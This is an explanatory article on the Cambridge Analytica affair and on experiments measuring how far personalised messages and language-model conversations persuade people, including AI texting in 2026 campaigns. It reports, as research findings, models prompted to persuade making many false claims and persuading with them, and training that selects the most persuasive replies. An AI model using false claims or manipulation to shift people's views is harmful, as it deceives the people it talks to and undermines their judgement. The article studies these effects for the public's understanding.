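# Cambridge Analytica and the debate over AI persuasion and manipulation

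## What Cambridge Analytica did and what investigators found

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked mainly on American elections and closed in 2018. It obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, most of whom had never dealt with it, and claimed it could sway voters with messages tailored to their personalities. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 ruling against the company, Noah Phillips wrote that it began in December 2013 as a Delaware firm within SCL Group, a British family of companies. Alexander Nix ran both Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections. The conservative billionaire Robert Mercer backed the firm, and according to MediaPost's *FTC Sues Cambridge Analytica Over Facebook Data Grab*, the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump both used it to target voters.

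Since 2018, people have used the name of Cambridge Analytica, now defunct, as shorthand for the fear that algorithms can manipulate the public. That fear now extends to large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write messages and hold conversations. In 2016 a consultancy needed copywriters for each variant of an advertisement, but a language model can write one for every voter. Jason Kint (2026) connects the scandal to AI for another reason in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. He argues that AI companies also ask the public to trust what they say about data, and that the legal system may take years to bring out the evidence.

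Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them. Psychographic targeting is microtargeting based on psychological traits, usually personality, rather than on age, place or party. Personality here means the standard Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Arguments about the company also depend on the difference between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion changes what people think or do by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or undermines their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A tailored advertisement can do either. It could persuade a nervous voter by showing them the true local burglary figures, or manipulate them by inventing a crime wave because they score high on neuroticism.

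### From a quiz to a voter list

In late 2013 or early 2014, Nix and his colleagues learned that researchers at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre had predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they "liked". Nix's team wanted to sell such predictions to campaigns, and mutual contacts led them to Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychology lecturer who studied Facebook data.

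Kogan also had an app already registered on Facebook, which made him an especially useful partner. Facebook had been letting developers collect data from an app's users and from those users' friends, even if the friends had never used the app. In April 2014 it announced that new apps could not collect friends' data, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL Elections on 4 June 2014 covering voters in 11 states.

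That summer a survey firm recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions, including a personality quiz, and to let the app, thisisyourdigitallife, read their Facebook profiles. Half initially refused to share their profiles. Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But it collected each user's Facebook ID, which links directly to their profile.

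Kogan now had each quiz taker's questionnaire answers and liked pages. He used them to train a model that predicted the traits from the likes alone, so he could score people who had not taken the quiz. He ran the model on the quiz takers' friends and generally treated a score as reliable only if the friend had liked at least 10 pages. Phillips put the American total at 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million friends, which is at least 185 friends for each person who had consented.

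To make personality scores useful to campaigns, GSR and SCL matched Facebook profiles to voter files by name, date of birth and location, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK data protection regulator. A single record could then hold a person's address, voting frequency, likely party and predicted personality. SCL ran further models on about 30 million of these records. Some of these models used likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association" to predict partisanship. Analysts used the models' results to find clusters of similar people as possible audiences for political advertising. The whole project cost Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections over $500,000. A second contract in January 2015 extended it to the other 39 states, with a more limited set of personality analyses.

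### How much likes reveal about one person

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known study behind the method. They began with a table that had a row for each Facebook user and a column for each of 55,000 possible likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they used singular value decomposition to reduce those columns to 100 components, each a pattern of likes that tend to occur together. They then used a person's position on these components to predict other facts about that person.

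*Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that, among more than 58,000 users, the model correctly predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between predicted and measured Big Five traits ranging from 0.29 to 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two later meta-analyses, which pooled many studies of this kind, found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* gives a range of 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion in one, and an average of about 0.3 in the other.

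A correlation of 0.40 means that the prediction accounts for 16% of the variation between people (0.40 squared). If scores follow the usual bell curve, a model that good puts a person on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a poor guide to an individual, but it may still be useful to an advertiser, who buys audiences. On the same assumptions, the tenth of voters with the highest predicted neuroticism would average about 0.7 standard deviations above the public in neuroticism, although more than a fifth of them would fall below the public average.

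The Cambridge researchers had made the stronger-sounding claim that their algorithm could potentially judge someone's personality better than the person's friends, family or even spouse. It was more accurate for people with many Facebook likes. But the claim only compares the algorithm with other people's guesses, and an algorithm can beat those and still often be wrong.

Cambridge Analytica's own models were probably less accurate than the published ones. The ICO found that they had some success with people whose data they were trained on, but that their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Nearly everyone on the company's list was new to the models, because they were friends of quiz-takers and had never taken the quiz themselves.

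### What the investigators found

Facebook learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data, according to AFP's *U.S. judge orders Meta to pay US$25 billion* (2026), and did not tell the public until 2018. In the meantime, it demanded that the data be deleted, and Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had complied. In March 2018, The Observer and The New York Times published investigations that drew on the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Official inquiries largely confirmed his account of the data harvest.

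Other parts of his account remained in dispute. Wylie told a parliamentary committee that Cambridge Analytica had shared data with AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that also worked for the Vote Leave campaign, as former MP Ian Lucas recalled in Byline Times (2021). AggregateIQ's Jeff Silvester denied this and any contract between the two businesses. The ICO found that AggregateIQ had built campaign software for SCL and placed advertisements for it, and that SCL had paid some of its Facebook bills directly. AggregateIQ maintained that it was only a software developer working for a client.

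In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan had deceived the quiz takers about what the app collected (FTC, 2019). Nix and Kogan settled and agreed to destroy the data and anything they had built from it. The company, by then bankrupt, never filed an answer. The agency's rules treat this as a waiver, so the commissioners took the facts in the complaint as true and ruled against the company that December by five votes to none, as The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* reported. The findings are official but uncontested, and they are narrow. In its summary of the decision, the FTC (2019) explained that an express promise to consumers is presumed to matter to them, so the commissioners did not need to ask how users had understood it and had no reason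 to ask whether the advertising worked.

The ICO had far more evidence. Its investigators examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, though some devices were encrypted or damaged and several senior figures refused interviews. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the results in a letter to Parliament on 2 October 2020.

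Her letter reports that SCL's data science consisted mostly of using free, widely available software libraries to try one standard model after another and keep whichever predicted best. Investigators saw no proprietary technology in it. In internal messages, some staff doubted the accuracy of the work and worried that it didn't match what their leaders were saying in public.

SCL claimed in its marketing material to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which Denham thought may have been an exaggeration. Her partial list of the company's data sets supports her. Someone who appeared in every set of individual records with a stated number of data points would have had a little over 4,100, and the largest set covered 100 million people. Most of this was ordinary commercial data from brokers. The personality inventories contained 10 data points for each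 of 30 million people.

Denham found no evidence that the company had taken part in the 2016 Brexit referendum, beyond some early work with membership data from UKIP, the anti-EU party. Kogan's data could not have played a role, because the data he passed to SCL covered registered voters in the United States. Some British coverage treated the letter as a general acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. The objection to the coverage is fair, because the same letter lists fines of £40,000 for Vote Leave and £15,000 for Leave.EU, for breaches that did not involve Kogan's data.

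### Did the Trump campaign use the scores?

The published evidence does not settle this. Denham wrote that campaigns had used at least some of Kogan's data, or models built from it, and that her office suspected the 2016 presidential race was among them. But her investigators could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used either. They found signs that SCL had applied similar models, based on predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee.

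Cambridge Analytica denied using the Facebook data on Trump's behalf. That denial doesn't rule out scoring voters for personality, which the company could have done without Kogan's files. Nix told Kogan that clients had given very positive feedback, but the two stopped working together in May 2015, before Trump entered the race.

The company's internal communications might have resolved the question. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in August 2020 that it could not obtain them because British authorities had already seized them. When MPs asked Denham about this at a UK Parliament hearing, she said the senators had never contacted her office to ask.

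### The New Mexico judgment

Most of the money paid over the affair has come from Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. The company agreed to a $5 billion penalty with the FTC in 2019 and a $725 million class action settlement in 2022. In August 2026 it agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459 million, as part of a much larger settlement over harms to children. Kint points out that those states gave up all claims connected with Cambridge Analytica, including any based on facts they do not yet know.

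New Mexico went to trial instead of joining that settlement. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law more than 43 million times, and on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered it to pay $25 billion, the largest fine in the company's history. The state had estimated that the breach exposed around 350,000 residents, The Business Journal reported at the start of the trial, but its lawyers argued that Facebook's public statements about privacy had deceived the whole population, including people who didn't use Facebook. The jurors accepted this argument and found 2.1 million violations, roughly one per resident, on each of a number of counts, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). With a maximum of $5,000 per violation, the total reached $220 billion before Mathew reduced it, Suzanne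 Smalley reported in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (2026).

The case concerned what Facebook told people, and the state did not need to show that Cambridge Analytica had changed anyone's vote. CNN's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico case* (2026) quotes Mathew on "a systematic pattern of deception at the core of Facebook's business model". He meant Facebook's promises that users controlled their data, and its later assurances about how it was dealing with misuse of that data. Meta said it would appeal and called the lawsuit an attempt to tax speech. One of its lawyers, Matt Nicholson, had already argued that the jurors did not find that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them.

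Emma Briant, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame who helped uncover the scandal, objects to this limit in *Meta’s $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm From the Cambridge Analytica* (2026). She argues that Meta has largely escaped accountability for the political exploitation of the data, because the penalty was for deceptive statements and not for what others did with the data. She is right about the scope of the case, and the releases that Meta bought in August make another trial on the subject less likely. How much harm the political use did depends partly on whether the targeting worked.

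### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Cambridge Analytica often mean at once that it misused data, that psychological targeting persuades people, and that such targeting decided elections. The investigations settled the first claim. The FTC's findings went uncontested, so no defence tested them, but the ICO used seized machines, contracts and interviews to reach a consistent account of how the data was harvested.

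None of these bodies tested whether psychological targeting persuades people. The ICO's evidence that the predictions were rough and staff were sceptical is a good reason to distrust the company's sales claims, but even rough predictions might help a campaign a little. Measuring that effect takes an experiment in which some people see a message matched to their traits and others see one that is not.

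Showing that the scores decided an election would take still more evidence: that a campaign used them, that the resulting messages changed votes, and that the number of votes changed exceeded the margin. For the Brexit referendum, the claim fails the first condition as far as Kogan's data is concerned, because the records he passed to SCL were of American voters. Investigators could not establish that Trump's 2016 campaign used the scores.

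## Experiments on tailoring a message to its reader

Cambridge Analytica's central claim was that a message tailored to a voter's personality persuades better than an ordinary one. To test any message, researchers randomly assign some people to read it and others, the control group, to read nothing persuasive. This should make the groups alike in everything except the message. The persuasive effect is the difference in their average attitudes afterwards, in points on a 0 to 100 scale unless stated otherwise.

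To measure what tailoring adds, researchers also need a group that reads the one message that works best across all readers. Suppose this generic message moves people 6 points relative to the control group and a tailored one moves them 6.5. Tailoring then adds 0.5 points, because the campaign could have gained the other 6 without any personal data. A consultant could still truthfully advertise the full 6.5.

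Some experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one, such as an advertisement written for extraverts but shown to introverts. If the matched message moves people 6.5 points and the mismatched one moves them only 5, the gap is 1.5 points, three times the 0.5 points the campaign gains by tailoring.

### Facebook ads matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known field test from before language models, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Their three Facebook campaigns advertised beauty products and mobile games and reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes that tend to go with a trait. For example, they used liking "Stargate" as a sign of introversion.

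The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Matz (2018) recalls in *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations* that the extraverts' version showed women dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". The introverts' version showed a woman alone and read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each version went to both extraverts and introverts. Women who saw the version that matched their personality were no more likely to click, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10.

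A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness. Those who saw a matching ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. The third campaign was for a puzzle game whose likely players were introverted. A relaxing ad drew 1.3 times as many clicks and 1.2 times as many installs as the company's usual high-energy ad.

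The first two results compare matched ads with mismatched ones. The published counts also allow a comparison with the best single ad, and matching has little advantage over that ad. Across both audiences, the beauty ad for introverts produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, against 15.1 for matched ads. This is a gain of 11%, compared with 54% over mismatched ads, and with only 390 purchases in the whole campaign, it could easily be chance. For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness did at least as well as its rival with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching.

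Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a different objection, that the researchers chose the audiences but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw which ad, favoring the people most likely to respond to it. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different sorts of people, which defeats the purpose of random assignment. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors accepted that such algorithms could undermine field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Even if they are right, the campaigns measured shopping, and ads probably influence purchases more easily than votes.

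### One personal attribute does as well as four

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political ads in survey experiments in 2022, as described in MIT News' *Study* (2023). More than 23,000 people first watched one of many video ads about either a US immigration bill or universal basic income, or joined a control group that received only basic information. The team used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. Another 5,000 people then saw the ad the model picked for them, the best single ad, a random ad, or just the basic information.

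The best single ad is the right benchmark for targeting. An ad chosen using one attribute, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than that benchmark, but using more attributes, up to four, brought no further benefit. A campaign could apparently get the whole advantage from a fact like party affiliation, without a personality score.

The size of the advantage also depended heavily on the policy, and it shrank in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He added that campaigns rarely learn whose minds they changed, which makes it harder for them to keep improving their targeting, as a shop can when it finds out who bought its product.

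### Language models that write for one reader

Tappin's team could only choose among finished ads, but a language model can write a new one for each reader. Personalization means giving the model facts about the reader so that it can adapt its argument.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that personalized messages were significantly more influential across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the simplest study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads, one for each end of a personality trait, and 120 participants chose the ad in each pair that they found more effective. Open, conscientious and extraverted people tended to prefer the ads written for them, but agreeable people did not. Later studies tested sneaker ads and speeches on climate policy, where personalization had an effect for some traits but not others.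 A final study of 297 people compared generic ads with ads that ChatGPT wrote for each participant's most pronounced trait.

The effects were weaker for outcomes closer to behaviour. When 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one climate speech, they rated matching messages as more effective, but matching did not make them significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

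In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a similar pattern for ads matched to readers' openness. British participants rated ten political ads from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. In two studies of real Facebook ads, with 440 and about 800 people, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between ad and reader. The drop was 0.03 points for ads rewritten by ChatGPT, and it was not statistically significant for ads rewritten by GPT-3.

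These effects are tiny. Simchon and colleagues call them small but argue that they add up, calculating that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, they count people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of the scale, and someone who does so may still vote as before.

Telling people that a message is targeted seems to make little difference. Matz and colleagues found that participants still preferred matching ads when they knew that an AI had written them for particular personalities. A later paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political ads that fitted the reader suspiciously well still had a persuasive advantage when they carried pop-up warnings.

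### Debates with GPT-4

The strongest result for personalization comes from conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate issues such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

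Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with personal data about a participant raised the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%. This figure is widely known and easy to misread as the effect of the personal data alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personalization. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the human, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 puts the gain from personal data at about 49%.

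That would still be a large gain, but the evidence for it is thin. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the difference between them barely reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). A small experiment that barely passes this threshold is likely to overstate the true effect. Human debaters gained nothing from having the same facts, although they had only minutes to use them. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalized and ordinary arguments. They suspect GPT-4 used the data to choose which points to raise.

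### Experiments that found little or no benefit

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a stricter design, in which GPT-4 wrote some messages using the reader's real political and demographic attributes, some using false ones, and some for no one in particular. All three kinds changed readers' views compared with a control group, but on average, correctly targeted messages were no more persuasive than the best untargeted message.

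In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried customized messages and interaction with an AI. Both approaches shifted attitudes significantly compared with a control group, but neither did much better than a single generic message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, and Science published it later that year. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three studies covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

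Because the researchers varied several things at once, they could estimate what each one added:

| Change | Compared with | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | A smaller model | 1.59 |
| Training to pick persuasive replies, open-source models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| Training to pick persuasive replies, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
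| A prompt to use facts and evidence | A prompt simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personalization | The same kind of conversation without personal data | 0.43 |

The two rows on training concern post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large amount of text. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the person's view most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

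Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies post-train in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

The researchers personalized messages in three ways. They put the participant's initial attitude and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that also included facts such as age, ideology and party, and let the reward model use all of this when choosing replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect in any of the studies. The average gain from personalizing was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. That gain is probably real, but it is less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation in the experiment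 moved people.

### Facts persuaded, including false ones

Making many checkable claims worked best. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Telling models to appeal to the reader's own moral values, which is close to what Cambridge Analytica was selling, worked less well than simply asking them to be persuasive.

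The extra claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and on a sample of them its ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 percentage points.

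The models' inaccuracy seems to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason they persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy still blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation, because the models gave people reasons they could check in principle, but many of those reasons were false, and few people can check two dozen claims in nine minutes.

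Combining the most effective settings gave an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what tailored messages are compared with. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals personalized for the wrong reader consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones, as the beauty campaign did, can therefore make matching look effective even when most of the gap comes from the mismatched message putting people off.

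The outcome a study measures also matters. Matz's and Simchon's experiments with language models relied mainly on people's ratings of messages, while the two Hackenburg studies and Argyle's measured attitudes. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. At that level, ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in the outcomes campaigns care about. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes chatbot experiments on charitable giving in which changing the conversational style altered trust and empathy without consistently altering donations. For this reason, it treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

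Salvi's team found a large benefit and the 2025 Science study found a small one, but both used conversations, so conversation alone cannot explain the large benefit. Length might be part of the explanation, because Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right point for the reader may have mattered more there than it does when a model can make 25 points. Personal data also has less to add in a conversation, since people reveal a good deal about themselves as they argue. But the simplest explanation is sample size. An experiment with 150 debates per version of GPT-4 can easily produce a large estimate by luck, which is much less likely with tens of thousands of participants.

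The experiments also differed in the data they used. Salvi's team and both Hackenburg studies gave models demographic and political facts, sometimes with the person's stated reasons, but no Big Five scores. The experiments that used personality mostly measured ratings, clicks or purchases. So the best evidence on changing political attitudes is about personalization in general, and psychographic targeting in the strict sense, the method associated with Cambridge Analytica, has had a weaker test.

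There is little reason to expect a better test to support the company's claim. Matz's and Simchon's experiments with language models used personality questionnaires that participants filled in themselves, whereas Cambridge Analytica had to predict most people's traits from their likes. If the benefit of matching a message to a trait rises in proportion to the trait, matching on a prediction that correlates at 0.4 with the real score would give only about 40% of an already small benefit.

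### Months of private conversation

None of these experiments gave a model nearly as much information as a chatbot can gather from a regular user. The richest profile in the 2025 Science study consisted of an attitude score, a short written explanation and nine other items. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have told it about their debts, marriage, health and fears. The assistant could also have a record of which arguments they had accepted.

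More data about the reader did not help much in the experiments so far, which is some evidence against a dramatic effect. But the extra data was mostly more of the same kind. Salvi and colleagues expect psychological traits or better prompts to produce stronger effects than their six facts did. The method of personalizing may also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which users preferred replies from models trained on user preference data to replies from models that had user information only in the prompt. Preferring a model's replies is different from being persuaded by them, but users who like an assistant will probably give it more chances to persuade them.

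Participants in these studies also met their persuader as strangers, usually once, and researchers paid them to stay. The studies therefore don't measure the effects of repetition or of trust built up over months. An average can also hide a minority who are much easier to influence, and a persuader with a long history of private conversations might be able to find them. The newest models in the 2025 Science study, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, are well behind those that people use in late 2026, which may make better use of personal information. A direct test would need people who already confide in an assistant. The assistant would try to persuade all of them, but could draw on their past conversations for only some.

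## AI persuasion in the laboratory and in real campaigns

Personal data adds little to a language model's persuasiveness, but talking to one can still shift people's views, even on whom to vote for. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments held before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, voters who had favoured the other side moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's candidate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. Typical ads have very little effect, however, so an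 effect several times larger can still be modest.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 text conversations. Like the 2025 *Science* study, the first three measured attitudes to UK policies before and after a chat, but the persuader was either an AI or a human and the chats lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The control group had a non-political chat with ChatGPT. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to argue with facts, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* study.

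The human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and some were given time and money to prepare. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the top 87 of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed to change minds online. The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

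| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. They then wrote longer messages with more checkable claims but were only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

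The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted the speed and length of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but both restrictions limit how much information an AI can deliver.

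Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The widely quoted "more than 3x" compares these two gains, not the total sums given. The canvassers' gain could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real giving. The canvassers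 also had to type, and the experiments did not test speech or face-to-face conversation.

By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

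The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, looked for AI-made ads by following press reports, searching for disclaimers and checking ads for AI visuals. By May 2026 it had found 33 ads, with about $20 million in spending. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending at $137 million in mid-October.

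*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The $187 million is less than 3% of the cycle's total ad spending, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts at $7 billion. The $187 million is also an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer on AI-generated ads and 69% of those found by September had none.

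Campaigns may have had a reason to leave disclaimers off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation in which voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer. The researchers put the disclaimer on both real and fake videos.

Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not change voters' minds. James Talarico, a Democrat, won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, AI-made videos that showed him saying or doing things he had not. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

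These ads are a poor test of either Cambridge Analytica's method or the laboratory results. AI helped produce them, but a television ad is the same for every viewer and involves no conversation.

### What happens when a chatbot texts 100,000 voters

Some campaigns came closer to the experiments by having chatbots text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A human almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* The bots also record what each voter wants, so a campaign can learn from the conversation some of what Cambridge Analytica tried to infer from Facebook likes.

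Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant made with the firm Convos to text undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is a reply rate of about 0.9%.

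Tadepalli cites another campaign with a rate of 1.7%. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave NPR a higher range of 5 to 10%, and said 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But he also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Sending several texts to the same person may explain part of the gap.

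Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people. At the Wisconsin rate, about 900 reply. If 10 to 20% of them stay for ten or more texts, the campaign has 90 to 180 real conversations. If one in ten of these people changes their vote, the campaign changes 9 to 18 votes. That assumption is generous, because even a 10-point average shift in attitude does not mean that 10% of people switch sides.

| Reply rate | Reply | Stay for ten or more texts | Change their vote |
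|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 900 | 90–180 | 9–18 |
| 1.7% (campaign cited by Tadepalli) | 1,700 | 170–340 | 17–34 |
| 10% (top of the vendor's range) | 10,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 100–200 |

Even by the vendor's best figure, texting changes at most one vote for every 500 people texted. That could decide a very close race, especially since a vote that switches sides moves the margin by two, but the effect is far too small to control the electorate.

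Texting also removes much of the AI's advantage over skilled humans. NPR reports that Convos advises campaigns to have the bot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. A bot that writes so briefly is closer to the slowed-down AI that only tied with the debaters. It would still be very persuasive, and unlike a debater, it could talk to thousands of people at once.

In a paper on how far persuasive chatbots threaten democracies, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading voters, including the cost of getting their attention. In their simulations, persuasion by language model cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, which they judged much easier to scale up. A saving of between a quarter and a half would matter to a campaign manager, but it would not make up for a reply rate of 1%.

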